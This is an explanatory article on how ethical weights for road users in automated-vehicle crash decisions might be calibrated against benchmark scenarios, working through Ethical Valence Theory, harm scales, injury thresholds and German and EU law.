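# Setting moral weights for road users in automated vehicles by fitting them to benchmark scenarios

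## What the weights are and why they need calibrating

An automated vehicle drives itself without human supervision, at least in some conditions. Suppose one is carrying three people down a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a child appears in its lane, too close for braking to help. The vehicle can continue straight and hit the child, swerve left into an oncoming car with two people inside, or swerve right into a wall. The software's developers must decide beforehand how it chooses among these crashes. One approach is to give each person a number, called an ethical weight, and multiply that person's expected harm by it. The software adds up the weighted harms for each action and takes the action with the smallest total. This is simple to program once the weights are set, but choosing them is harder. One way is to decide first what the car should do in a set of fully described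 traffic cases, then look for weights that make it do those things.

### The Ethical Valence Theory

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) simulated this street case in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* to try out their Ethical Valence Theory. They present the work as a "what if" study of how vehicles would choose under the theory and do not recommend any of the settings. The theory applies only in a dilemma situation, when the software predicts that every available action will end in a collision. Its three parts are the claim, the valence and the moral profile.

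Each road user, including passengers, has a claim, which is a reason for the vehicle not to harm them. The worse the injury they face, the stronger their claim. A pedestrian in the path of a fast car usually has a stronger claim than a passenger inside it. Who a person is affects their claim only if it changes the likely injury, as old age can. The theory takes claims from moral philosophy. Philosophers would call them pro tanto reasons, meaning reasons that count towards an action without settling what to do. When claims conflict in a dilemma, the vehicle has to act on the strongest.

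In Evans and colleagues' theory, a road user's valence is a rank or class based on how acceptable society finds it to favour that person's claim. It sets how much weight the vehicle gives the claim when deciding what to do. Evidence for claims comes from injury statistics, and evidence for valences comes from studies of public opinion. Evans and colleagues think the theory needs both because a policy that minimised harm but ignored public expectations might put people off automated vehicles altogether, and then nobody would get the safety benefits.

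The moral profile is a decision rule that combines the two and determines when the vehicle favours its passengers and when it favours people outside. Evans and colleagues test two profiles. Under risk-averse altruism, the vehicle protects the road user with the highest valence unless the danger to its own passengers is severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless the danger to someone with a higher valence is severe. A danger is severe if the crash would change a person's speed by more than a cut-off, typically the change at which one crash in ten causes a serious injury.

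### A ranking with no numbers in it

The software needs a hierarchy of road users to run either profile. Evans and colleagues built an example from two features, age and type of road user.

| Class | Age group | Type of road user |
|---|---|---|
| A | Young (0–18) | Pedestrian |
| B | Old (65 and over) | Pedestrian |
| C | Young (0–18) | Vehicle passenger |
| D | Old (65 and over) | Vehicle passenger |
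| E | Adult (18–65) | Pedestrian |
| F | Adult (18–65) | Vehicle passenger |

The order of the classes is based on survey findings that people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. When cars hold several people, the car with the higher-ranked occupants comes first, so a car with a C and a D ranks above a car with a C and an F. With only six classes, two road users will often share one, and they are then ranked by the size of the harm. In the street case, the child on foot is in class A, the oncoming car holds a C and a D, and the automated vehicle holds a C and two Fs. The child therefore ranks first, the oncoming car second and the automated vehicle last.

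The letters give only an order. A comes before B, but the table doesn't list the distance between them, so we can't tell from it whether the step from A to B is as large as the step from E to F.

Evans and colleagues class all three possible crashes, with the child, the wall or the oncoming car, as severe at 15 metres per second. Risk-averse altruism therefore stops trying to protect the child and minimises the passengers' expected harm, so the car hits the child. Under threshold egoism, the child and the oncoming car both outrank the passengers and both face severe danger, so the car hits the wall. At half the speed, hitting the child or the wall falls below the severity threshold, and the altruist car hits the wall while the egoist car hits the child. In all of these runs, the software checks who ranks first and whether a crash passes the threshold, and never multiplies a harm by a rank.

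### The weighted sum

Four of the five authors came back to the theory three years later. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, worked valences into several decision rules, and one of these is a weighted sum. For each action, take every road user's expected harm, multiply it by that road user's ethical weight, and add up the results. Then choose the action with the smallest sum. In symbols:

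$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{i} w_i \, h_i(a)$$

Here $a$ is an available action, $h_i(a)$ is the expected harm to road user $i$ under that action, and $w_i$ is the ethical weight of road user $i$. "Arg min" means the action with the smallest sum. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all the weights doubles every sum and doesn't change the choice.

An action's expected harm is the average severity of injury across its possible results, with each result counted in proportion to its probability. In the street case, a collision has a severity of 15.71 for the child, which is a change of speed scaled up for how fragile a pedestrian is. A car that aims straight ahead stays on course with probability 0.8, so the child's expected harm is 0.8 × 15.71, or 12.57. A car that aims at the wall still has a 0.1 chance of straying into the child, so the child's expected harm is 1.57.

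An earlier, simpler form of the rule appears in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020). In a simulation without valences, one version of the vehicle minimised the sum of expected harms, as a utilitarian would. This is the weighted rule with every weight set to 1. It needs no calibrating, because a unit of harm counts the same whoever suffers it.

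Moving to a sum is a substantial change to the theory. In 2020 Evans and colleagues had borrowed a restriction from contractualism, a family of moral theories built around principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under that restriction, the vehicle had to consider how each person fares individually and could not add claims together, so many small claims could never outweigh one large one. A weighted sum adds the claims, so enough moderate harms can outweigh a grave one. (Evans and colleagues offer the sum alongside contractarian and egalitarian rules and have not committed themselves to it.) Calculating the sum requires the size of each claim, which an order of preference does not supply.

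### Why an order is not enough

The published figures for the street case show the difficulty, though Evans and colleagues did not run the weighted sum on them. These are the expected harms at 15 metres per second, with each vehicle counting as one road user whatever the number of people inside:

| Action | Harm to automated vehicle | Harm to oncoming car | Harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the oncoming car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
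| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

When a child is in the road, the hierarchy alone determines the action. Any weights that follow its order, with the child's largest and the automated vehicle's smallest, make hitting the wall the preferred choice.

If an adult replaces the child, the harm figures stay the same, because they depend on the type of road user and the kind of collision but not on the pedestrian's age. The ranking changes, though. An adult on foot is in class E and both cars carry somebody in class C, so the order becomes oncoming car, automated vehicle, pedestrian. With weights of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 respectively, the total weighted harm is 15.62 for hitting the pedestrian and 14.05 for hitting the wall, so the automated vehicle hits the wall. If the pedestrian's weight is 0.6 instead, the totals become 11.85 and 13.58, and the vehicle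 hits the pedestrian. Hitting the oncoming car comes to about 25 in both cases. Both sets of weights follow the hierarchy, but the decision switches at a pedestrian weight of about 0.76, and the classes A to F don't determine whether the right weight is above or below that.

Other schemes have tipping points of this kind too. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with four candidate trajectories, each scored by how well it fits the reasons of the agents involved. Small changes in the agents' weights could change which trajectory scored highest. Because the scores measure agreement with people's reasons rather than injury, the result doesn't show how often crash decisions would flip. But the mechanism is the same, in that a gradual change in a weight can abruptly change which action is chosen.

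### Valence and ethical weight

Valence and ethical weight are therefore different, though the literature tends to conflate them. (Evans and colleagues describe a valence as a weight added to a claim.) A valence is a class that expresses a social judgment, such as "a child on foot comes before an adult passenger". An ethical weight is a number that someone derives from that class, such as "a unit of harm to the child counts 1.8 times as much". Two people can agree on every valence in the table and still disagree about every weight, and as the example of the adult pedestrian shows, they may then prefer different crashes. Evans and colleagues make a similar distinction in a footnote on parameter fitting, where they exclude the valence from the parameters to fit and leave it to society's sense of what is acceptable. On this reading, calibration adjusts the weights and takes the valences as given.

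The idea of using numbers is older than the hierarchy. All this work grew out of AVEthics, a French project that joined philosophers, roboticists and social psychologists. In an early outline of the project, *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, Dogan, Chatila and colleagues planned to assign a numerical value to each entity in traffic, and a special "self" value because a vehicle's passengers may not share an ethics of self-sacrifice. They traced the word "valence" to a 1938 study of driving by Gibson and Crooks, where it meant something like the hazard of a possible action. The term is now applied to people instead. In the grant summary, *Ethics policy for automated vehicles*, Dogan (2016) also promised weighing rules, a numerical model to run on use cases, and end users' judgments of the results. Neither document gives a method for deriving the numbers from what people find acceptable.

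### The calibration proposal

Evans and colleagues raise the question of how to calibrate such weights in their 2023 chapter and answer it in a single sentence. They suggest that one might define a set of standard use cases, with the desired result for each, and then search for the range of weights that "produce the best acceptable results". They did not carry this out, and the chapter contains no list of use cases, desired results or fitted weights. In a separate passage, they propose using specially selected dilemma situations to fit the weights that would steer the car in normal driving, but they did not carry that out either.

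Calibration derives the weights from judgments about what the vehicle should do in particular cases. Far more people have a view on whether the car should steer into the wall than on whether harm to a child should count 1.8 or 2.3 times as much as harm to an adult. A standard use case, or benchmark scenario, is a fully described traffic case used to set or test the weights. Its desired outcome is the action that those responsible say the vehicle should take.

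The sentence also specifies a range of weights rather than a single best value, which makes sense because different weights can produce the same outcome. Suppose the car should choose the wall over the adult pedestrian. With the other two weights held at 1.1 and 1.0, every pedestrian weight between 0.76 and 1.0 produces that outcome and preserves the ranking, and there is no reason to prefer any of them based on this case alone. Adding a second scenario may narrow the range or leave no weight that satisfies both.

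"Best acceptable" is more ambiguous, and its two possible readings call for different searches. It could mean all the sets of weights under which the rule gives the desired outcome in every benchmark scenario, which is the natural sense of an acceptable range. It could also mean the weights that come closest when no set gets every scenario right.

Making a procedure out of the proposal takes seven steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

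1. Fix the decision rule and the harm scale. The rule multiplies weight by harm, so a weight fitted on one scale means something else on another.
2. Decide which differences between road users may carry a weight at all. The example hierarchy relies on age, and not everyone would allow that.
3. Choose the benchmark scenarios and state the desired outcome of each.
4. Search for the weights under which the rule gives those outcomes.
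5. Where people disagree about the outcomes, estimate the weights from their conflicting answers.
6. Put the weights into the driving software and test them, including on scenarios that played no part in the fitting.
7. Ask whether a good fit gives anyone a reason to accept the weights. A set of weights can reproduce every desired outcome and still be wrong, if the outcomes were wrong to begin with.

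## Fixing the decision rule and the harm scale first

Suppose an automated vehicle cannot avoid a crash and has two possible actions. Action A gives its passenger and a nearby cyclist an expected harm of 4 each. Action B gives the passenger 1 and the cyclist 6. With the passenger's weight set to 1 and the cyclist's written as $w$, the weighted sum is $4 + 4w$ for A and $1 + 6w$ for B, so the vehicle picks A only if $w$ is greater than 1.5. If the people responsible want the vehicle to pick A, they can use any weight above 1.5.

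If the harm scale understated every cyclist's injuries by half, the same two crashes would score 2 and 3 for the cyclist instead of 4 and 6, and the vehicle would pick A only if $w$ were greater than 3. The weight would have doubled to make up for the scale, even though nobody had changed their mind about cyclists.

This happens because the rule uses only the product of weight and harm. If the true harm $h_i$ is $k$ times the measured harm $\tilde{h}_i$, then

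$$w_i h_i = w_i (k \tilde{h}_i) = (k w_i)\, \tilde{h}_i$$

and a search for weights will return $k w_i$ instead of $w_i$. As long as $k$ is the same in every scenario, the vehicle makes exactly the same choices with the wrong scale and the inflated weight as it would with the right scale and the right weight. No benchmark scenario could expose the error, and nobody could read the fitted number as a statement about how strong a cyclist's claim is. If $k$ changes from crash to crash, for instance with speed, a single weight can correct the scale in one crash and will be wrong in the next.

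### From speed change to expected harm

Evans and colleagues built their harm scale in 2020 and used it again in 2023. It starts from the change in a person's speed during the crash. When two vehicles collide, the model assumes that they stick together, and conservation of momentum then gives their common velocity afterwards:

$$m_k v_k + m_l v_l = (m_k + m_l)\, v_f$$

Here $m$ is mass, $v_k$ and $v_l$ are the velocities at impact, and $v_f$ is the final velocity. The lighter vehicle changes speed more. In a head-on crash between the 2,105 kg and 1,065 kg cars that De Moura and colleagues simulated, the people in the lighter car undergo nearly twice the change in speed. A wall stops the car, so $v_f$ is zero. A pedestrian barely slows the car, so the model assigns the car's velocity to the pedestrian and no harm to the passengers.

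The next step multiplies the speed change by a vulnerability constant, $c_k$:

$$h_k = c_k \, \lVert v_f - v_k \rVert, \qquad c_k = \frac{1}{1 - P_k(\text{MAIS3+})}$$

MAIS3+ is a standard threshold for serious injury, meaning at least one injury graded 3 or higher on the six-point Abbreviated Injury Scale. $P_k$ is the probability that the crash injures person $k$ that badly. The constant is 1 when there is no such risk, 1.11 when the risk is 10%, 2 when it is 50% and 10 when it is 90%. Although it is called a constant, it rises with speed because the risk does. Evans and colleagues admit that this represents vulnerability imperfectly. They would have preferred to fit harm directly to crash records, but open databases lack impact speeds.

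The last step averages over what might happen once the vehicle commits to an action $a$:

$$h_k^{\text{exp}}(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\, h_k(a, s')$$

Each $s'$ is a possible result and $p(s' \mid a)$ is its probability. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 in the street case are fixed placeholders, which become 0.9 and 0.1 for a manoeuvre at the edge of the vehicle's range. Evans and colleagues also assume that the vehicle knows exactly where everybody is. Errors at this stage also carry over into the weights. In the published street case, the same head-on crash has a probability of 0.9 when calculating the oncoming car's expected harm and 0.8 when calculating the automated vehicle's. For that action, a passenger weight about 12% higher would hide the discrepancy.

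Averaging also builds in a judgment about risk, because it counts a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 40 the same as a certain harm of 4. Someone who thinks the vehicle should take more care to avoid the first can't express that through a person's weight, which multiplies both equally. They would have to change the decision rule or the harm scale.

### What counts as a serious crash

Both moral profiles depend on a cut-off for severe danger. Evans and colleagues use these speed changes:

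| Type of collision | Threshold (m/s) | Threshold (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6.94 | 25 |
| Car, frontal | 7.78 | 28 |
| Car, rear | 10.56 | 38 |
| Car, driver's side | 5.56 | 20 |
| Car, passenger's side | 6.39 | 23 |

The car figures come from *Exploration of vehicle impact speed* (Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues, 2016) and use the usual criterion in road-safety research, a 10% risk of MAIS3+ injury. *Proposed vehicle impact speed* (2015), an earlier paper by the same team, describes the American crash data behind such figures. The data cover belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, in cars from 2002 or later that did not roll over, so a child in the back seat or an 80-year-old passenger may be in serious danger at a lower speed.

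The pedestrian figure has a different origin. Kröyer (2015), in *Is 30 km/h a 'safe' speed?*, related injuries in Swedish accidents to the mean travel speed at the site. Drivers often brake before hitting someone, so impact speed is usually lower than travel speed, and a travel-speed threshold is too high when applied to impacts. Jurewicz and colleagues put the pedestrian threshold at about 20 km/h, and Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, found a 10% risk at 24 km/h, so the differences are modest.

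Estimates for people in cars differ much more. For a head-on crash between equal cars, the 2015 paper by Jurewicz and colleagues suggests a critical speed of about 30 km/h, while Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment, puts the safe speed at 55 km/h on the same 10% criterion. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) attributes variation in the literature to differences between studies. For calibration, the gap between the thresholds for people on foot and people in cars matters more than either threshold. That gap is 3 km/h in the table above but 30 km/h by Autoliv's figures, which put the pedestrian limit at 25 km/h. A pedestrian weight fitted on one scale would therefore be wrong on the other.

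### A pedestrian as sturdy as a belted passenger

The 2020 example contains an error of this kind. In its faster version, the child on foot undergoes a speed change of 14.1 m/s and has a harm of 15.71, while the passengers who hit the wall undergo 14.2 m/s and have a harm of 15.80. Harm divided by speed change is about 1.11 in both cases, so the scale treats a child struck by a car as no more fragile than a belted adult behind a crumple zone.

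The likely cause is that 1.11 is the constant for a 10% risk, which is the risk at the threshold speeds, not at 14 m/s. All the published harms fit a constant of 1.11 for speed changes above the threshold and 1 for those below it. In the slower version, for example, the child's speed change and harm are both 5.63, and the figures for the wall are both 6.07.

Monfort and Mueller analysed 202 American crashes and found that a pedestrian's risk of MAIS3+ injury reaches 50% at 49 km/h. The child's 14.1 m/s is 51 km/h, so the constant should be at least 2 and the harm about 28. This is a rough guide for a child, because their sample included nobody under 16. The constant also depends on the vehicle. By their formula, the risk at 51 km/h is about 43% if the bonnet is at the median height for passenger cars, which would make the constant 1.7, and 83% if it is at the median height for pickup trucks,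 which would make it nearly 6.

Suppose 1.11 is about right for the belted passengers, as Autoliv's figure implies. The child's harm is then too small by a factor of about 1.8, and weights fitted to this crash would have to make up the difference. A developer who found that pedestrians needed a weight of 1.8 might report that society values their claims almost twice as highly as passengers' claims, when the people consulted had valued them equally and the whole 1.8 was biomechanics. (On Jurewicz and colleagues' lower thresholds, the passengers' constant is too small as well, and the shortfall between the two would be less.)

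The weight of 1.8 would still be a problem even if everyone understood where it came from. In the slower version, the child's risk of serious injury is under 10% and a constant of 1 is nearly correct, so the same weight would make the vehicle protect pedestrians far more than anyone had asked for.

### Using the injury risk itself

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this particular problem. Their harm is a number between 0 and 1 that follows the probability of a MAIS3+ injury:

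$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The speed change $\Delta v$ comes from the masses, speeds and angle of the two road users, again by conservation of momentum. The coefficients $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_{\text{area}}$, which depends on where the impact lands, come from a logistic regression on American crash records. Geisslinger and colleagues fit the regression separately for protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists, so the harm scale already accounts for a pedestrian's fragility. They leave out age and gender. Risk is the probability of a collision times $H$, and corresponds to Evans and colleagues' expected harm.

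The two scales rank crashes for a given pedestrian in the same order but space them very differently. The table compares the scales using Monfort and Mueller's risk estimates for an average vehicle and an average adult.

| Impact speed | Risk of MAIS3+ injury | Speed change × constant | Harm from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 km/h | 10% | 7.4 | 0.10 |
| 49 km/h | 50% | 27 | 0.50 |
| 68 km/h | about 86% | about 135 | 0.86 |

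Harm grows fivefold from 49 to 68 km/h on the first scale and by about 70% on the second. Consequently, the two scales can lead to different decisions when a vehicle that minimizes total harm, with equal weights for everyone, must hit either one pedestrian at 68 km/h or two at 49 km/h. On the first scale, the totals are 135 for the one and 54 for the two, so it hits the two. On the second, they are 0.86 and 1.00, so it hits the one. Changing the pedestrian weight cannot make the scales agree, because the same weight applies to all three people.

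There is a good case for the steeper scale here. Monfort and Mueller put the risk of death at 50% at 68 km/h and below 10% at 49 km/h. A scale that stops at MAIS3+ doesn't capture that difference, since it counts a broken thigh and a fatal head injury each as one serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Their reluctance is reasonable, but any harm scale has to assign values to both, and theirs treats them as equal.

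### Counting vulnerability twice and people once

The opposite mistake is to put vulnerability into both the harm and the weight. This is easy to do because the surveys behind the example hierarchy found that people want to spare the vulnerable, who also suffer more harm in the same crash. Evans and colleagues warn about age for this reason, since it can affect both a person's claim and their valence. The effect on the claim is large, since Monfort and Mueller's figures give a 70-year-old pedestrian about 2.4 times a 40-year-old's odds of serious injury. If the harm scale already includes this difference, adding weight "because older people are fragile" counts their fragility twice.

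A search for weights would correct the double count, because it returns a smaller weight once the scale includes vulnerability. The double count happens when someone sets a weight by hand from survey results or carries a weight from one scale to another. For example, the pedestrian weight of 1.8 made up for vulnerability missing from the scale. If engineers later add vulnerability to the scale and keep that weight, the child's weighted harm comes to more than three times the original 15.71.

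Headcounts cause a similar problem when each vehicle counts as one road user. A weight fitted to a car carrying three people reflects all three, but the same weight will still be used when the car carries only one. In the street case with equal weights, counting each person separately changes the choice from hitting the wall to hitting the pedestrian.

Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, do count people. They compare driving into a barrier with driving into pedestrians, measuring severity by how deeply the car crumples for its occupants and by impact speed for pedestrians. Each measure has five matching severity levels. The middle level is where the crumple zone is used up, which they equate with hitting a pedestrian at about 15.7 m/s. The levels score 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 per person, with intermediate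 values between them. The vehicle multiplies the score by the number of people and chooses the crash with the lower total.

Pickering and Burnham made their harm scale steep to steer the vehicle away from the worst crashes. On that scale, one person at the top level outweighs 24 people at the level below. They value everyone equally, so their system has no ethical weights, but the harm scale already settles the contested question of how to weigh the number of people harmed against the severity of the harm.

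### Two profiles without weights

Once the harm scale is fixed, the decision rule can still change a weight's effect or remove that effect entirely. Under risk-averse altruism, the software first discards every action that puts the vehicle's own passengers in severe danger. It then takes the remaining action with the least expected harm to the road user with the highest valence, breaking ties in favour of the passengers. If no action remains, it minimises the passengers' expected harm. Threshold egoism follows the same steps with the passengers and the highest-valence road user swapped.

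There are no weights to fit here, so one could calibrate only the ranking and the cut-off. The cut-off needs care because the car thresholds refer to the change in a vehicle's own speed, but Evans and colleagues compare them with the difference between the two vehicles' speeds before the crash. In the slower street case that difference is 14.87 m/s, so they class the head-on crash as severe and the altruist car hits the wall. But the head-on crash would change the passengers' own speed by only about 5.1 m/s, below the threshold of 7.78 m/s.

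If the software used that figure, it would not discard the head-on crash. The child's expected harm is 0.56 whether the car hits the wall or the oncoming car, so the choice depends on the tie-break. The passengers' expected harm is 4.86 at the wall and 4.08 in the head-on crash, so the altruist car would hit the oncoming car, whose occupants do face severe danger.

### Three rules with weights

The 2023 chapter by Evans and colleagues adds weights to three rules. Under the utilitarian rule, the vehicle minimises the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\, h_i(a)$.

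The contractarian rule draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. The vehicle looks for the action whose largest weighted harm is smallest, provided that everyone else stays below a danger threshold $\tau$. Evans and colleagues describe this version in words, which come to roughly the following:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \max_i \, w_i\, h_i(a) \quad \text{subject to } h_j(a) \le \tau \text{ for all others } j$$

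The 2020 version used a different condition and had no weights. It first found the action that spread harm most evenly, and then allowed the vehicle to reduce the largest harm only if nobody else ended up worse off than under that action. In the 2023 version, if the vehicle can't keep people below the threshold, the valences determine whose need is greatest. The vehicle must also follow the traffic code and not endanger people who had no part in the situation, for instance by driving on the pavement. These restrictions apply before any weighing, so no choice of weights will make the vehicle mount an empty pavement, even if that is the desired outcome of a benchmark scenario.

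The egalitarian rule multiplies each weighted harm by a measure of inequality:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_i w_i \,\bigl(h_i(a) - \bar{h}(a)\bigr)^2\, h_i(a)$$

Evans and colleagues call the middle factor a variance. De Moura and colleagues' worked figures match the squared gap between a road user's expected harm and the average for that action, $\bar{h}(a)$, which is the form written here. If an action harms everyone equally, every gap is zero and so is the total, whatever the weights. An action that does a harm of 10 to each of two people therefore scores better than one that does harms of 1 and 2. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it seems decisive against the formula as it stands.

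De Moura and colleagues simulated the unweighted versions of all three rules from the same starting point. The speeds were too low to register on the fatality curves they used, so they set every vulnerability constant to 1. The vehicle hit a pedestrian under each rule, at 3.1 m/s under the utilitarian rule, 4 m/s under the contractarian and 4.5 m/s under the egalitarian. Under the egalitarian rule, it sped up and was predicted to hit both pedestrians. They concede that this rule did the most damage in this example and suggest trying a measure other than variance.

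The example of the passenger and the cyclist shows how this affects fitting. Action A causes a harm of 4 to each of them, while action B causes a harm of 1 to the passenger and 6 to the cyclist. Assume that the passenger's weight is 1, the cyclist has the higher valence, and the contractarian danger threshold is too high to matter. For the two profiles, also assume for simplicity that the cut-off for severe danger is on the same scale as harm.

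| Decision rule | The vehicle chooses A if |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | the cyclist's weight is above 1.5 |
| Smallest largest weighted harm | the cyclist's weight is above 0.67 |
| Egalitarian | always |
| Risk-averse altruism | the cut-off is above 4 |
| Threshold egoism | the cut-off is below 6 |

The figure of 0.67 comes from comparing the largest weighted harm under each option. When the cyclist's weight $w$ is below 1, the largest harm under A is the passenger's 4. The largest under B is the cyclist's $6w$, as long as that exceeds the passenger's 1, and $6w$ is greater than 4 once $w$ passes two-thirds. When $w$ is above 1, the largest harm is $4w$ under A and $6w$ under B, so A's is always smaller.

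Suppose everyone agrees that the vehicle should choose A, and a developer fits the cyclist's weight under the contractarian rule. A weight of 1 passes and looks impartial. If the manufacturer then switches to the weighted sum but keeps that weight, the totals are 8 for A and 7 for B, and the vehicle chooses B.

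## Deciding which differences between road users may carry a weight

Each difference that carries a weight gives the developers another value to fit and to defend to the people it disadvantages. The candidates are the type of road user, physical vulnerability, being the vehicle's passenger, responsibility for the danger, age, and social traits such as occupation. Evans and colleagues don't say which of these should go into a valence, and they expect most choices to stay controversial. They warned in 2020 that official guidelines might allow very few of them. Some of those limits have since become law in Germany.

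### The legal limits

The German transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives, whose report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty ethical rules. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features in unavoidable accidents, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although the commission accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

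These rules are only advice. *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the government adopted an action plan to implement them in August 2017. In 2021, parliament made part of rule 9 binding by writing it into the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e of the act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, Bundesministerium der Justiz edition) requires a vehicle that drives itself in an approved area to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not apply any further weighting based on personal characteristics. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, still listed the 2021 provisions as current law in May 2026.

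The law is narrower than rule 9. Its ban covers dangers to life, so read literally, it does not apply to a weight used only when the worst likely result is a broken leg. The law also does not ban offsetting victims against one another. It therefore rules out some weights but still allows a weighted sum.

The commission's position is harder to reconcile with a weighted sum, which trades one person's harm against another's even when every weight is 1. The commission thought that software which minimises the number of victims might be acceptable if it lowers everybody's risk equally, since nobody knows beforehand who will be in the accident. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest even though it harms a few people who can't be identified in advance. But it refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several, and its members could not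 agree about cases where several people are already in imminent danger. In the street case, the people in the oncoming car are in no danger until the automated vehicle steers at them, so hitting them looks like a sacrifice whatever the total harm.

In its notes to the 2021 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German government bases the ban on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity, life and bodily integrity. It also argues that nobody could regulate dilemmas case by case, because any list of cases would have gaps, and that general rules set limits for programmers better. This argument poses a problem for calibration, which starts from a list of cases. A defender of calibration could reply that developers fit weights so that the software can handle cases that aren't on the list.

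An expert group made non-binding recommendations to the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, take the recommendations to exclude discrimination by personal characteristics in critical situations, while asking for a commensurate level of safety for vulnerable road users. (Lütge also sat on the German commission.) On that reading, the recommendations leave room for a weight that favours pedestrians and cyclists.

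Poszler and colleagues report a different limit in the European Commission's later rules for automated vehicles, and in British and Canadian government documents. A vehicle must not put its passengers' safety ahead of that of people outside. The EU rules bind manufacturers who want EU-wide approval. For driverless vehicles, this approval is still available only for small series of up to 1,500, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. *According to Whose Morals?*, a 2025 article by a legal theorist and a vehicle engineer, describes the requirements of the EU's AI Act as procedural, such as record-keeping and human oversight, with no rule about whom to protect.

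UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, limits the vehicle's actions instead of its weights. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, sets out its three conditions for swerving:

- The manoeuvre must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the vehicle's predicted path.
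- It must not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably.

The regulation is binding in the EU, but only for systems that expect a human driver to take over on request. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they were dropping such systems. Hölzer still expects the requirements for them to shape the development of more automated vehicles.

If these conditions applied to the street case, the second condition would rule out hitting the oncoming car. Whether the vehicle could hit the wall depends on how one reads the first. If the manoeuvre must be at least as safe for each group separately, the vehicle could not hit the wall, because the published harm to the passengers is 12.64 at the wall and 2.46 if the vehicle hits the pedestrian. If the comparison is between totals, it could, because the total harm is 14.21 at the wall and 16.71 if it hits the pedestrian. Comparing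 totals still requires somebody to decide how much each group's harm counts.

### Road-user type and vulnerability

Road-user type is probably the easiest difference to defend under German law, because being on foot is a circumstance nearly everyone is in sometimes. Evans and colleagues thought the commission's rule would permit only such categories, for example cyclists and pedestrians, perhaps grouped by vulnerability. A European technical standard that Poszler and colleagues cite also bases risk calculations on physical properties such as mass and movement.

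But a good harm scale already accounts for a crash injuring a pedestrian more than a belted passenger, so a pedestrian weight above 1 needs some other reason. One such reason is that fairness depends on who creates the risk. A person on foot is light and slow and endangers almost nobody, while people in cars endanger others for their own convenience. Poszler and colleagues use this argument to suggest that automated vehicles could accept more risk for their occupants in critical situations. They also cite a demand that automated vehicles help reduce the disproportionate risk some groups of road users now face.

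Both arguments are about groups, but a crash involves particular people. The passenger may have walked everywhere all week, and the pedestrian may have just parked a truck. A weight for the whole class could be fair on average and still be unfair to these two people.

The line between a type of road user and a personal feature isn't sharp either. An engineer could reasonably treat wheelchair users as a class of road user because they move at a particular speed and sit at a particular height, but a lawyer could just as reasonably call that a distinction by physical constitution. In an interview with Just Auto, Lütge said that human dignity rules out programming a car to hit "the man with the walking frame" if in doubt. Giving people with walking frames extra protection would avoid that objection, but it would still conflict with the wording of rule 9, which covers any distinction, favourable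 or not.

Sensors also detect type better than they detect other differences between road users, though they often get it wrong. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, degrades in rain, fog and snow. Cameras work poorly in glare and darkness, and radar is too coarse to tell vulnerable people from objects. *According to Whose Morals?* points out that combining the signals can also add a delay of dozens of milliseconds. Hölzer adds that children are harder to detect because they are small, and that some groups may be underrepresented in the training data.

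Such errors act like weights. Suppose the software is 90% sure that an adult is a person and 60% sure that a child is, and scales expected harm by these probabilities. Harm to the child then counts only two-thirds as much as the same harm to the adult, even though both weights are 1. A developer could set every weight equal in order to obey the law and still produce a vehicle that protects children less than adults.

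Individual frailty is much harder to detect than road-user type. A camera might pick out a walking frame, but not brittle bones.

### The vehicle's own passengers

Distinguishing people inside the vehicle from people outside it requires no sensor. It is less certain how well protected the passengers are. The injury thresholds for people in cars assume that they are wearing seat belts, but the German government, in its notes to the 2021 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, doubted that driverless vehicles could monitor seat-belt use.

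The case for favouring passengers rests on their relationship with the vehicle. Evans and colleagues suggest that a passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf, and so expect it to favour her and her family. A car that ignored these ties might strike her as what the philosopher Derek Leben calls a "morally superior robot villain". Evans and colleagues conclude only that being the passenger is one relevant fact among several, not that her interests should override everyone else's.

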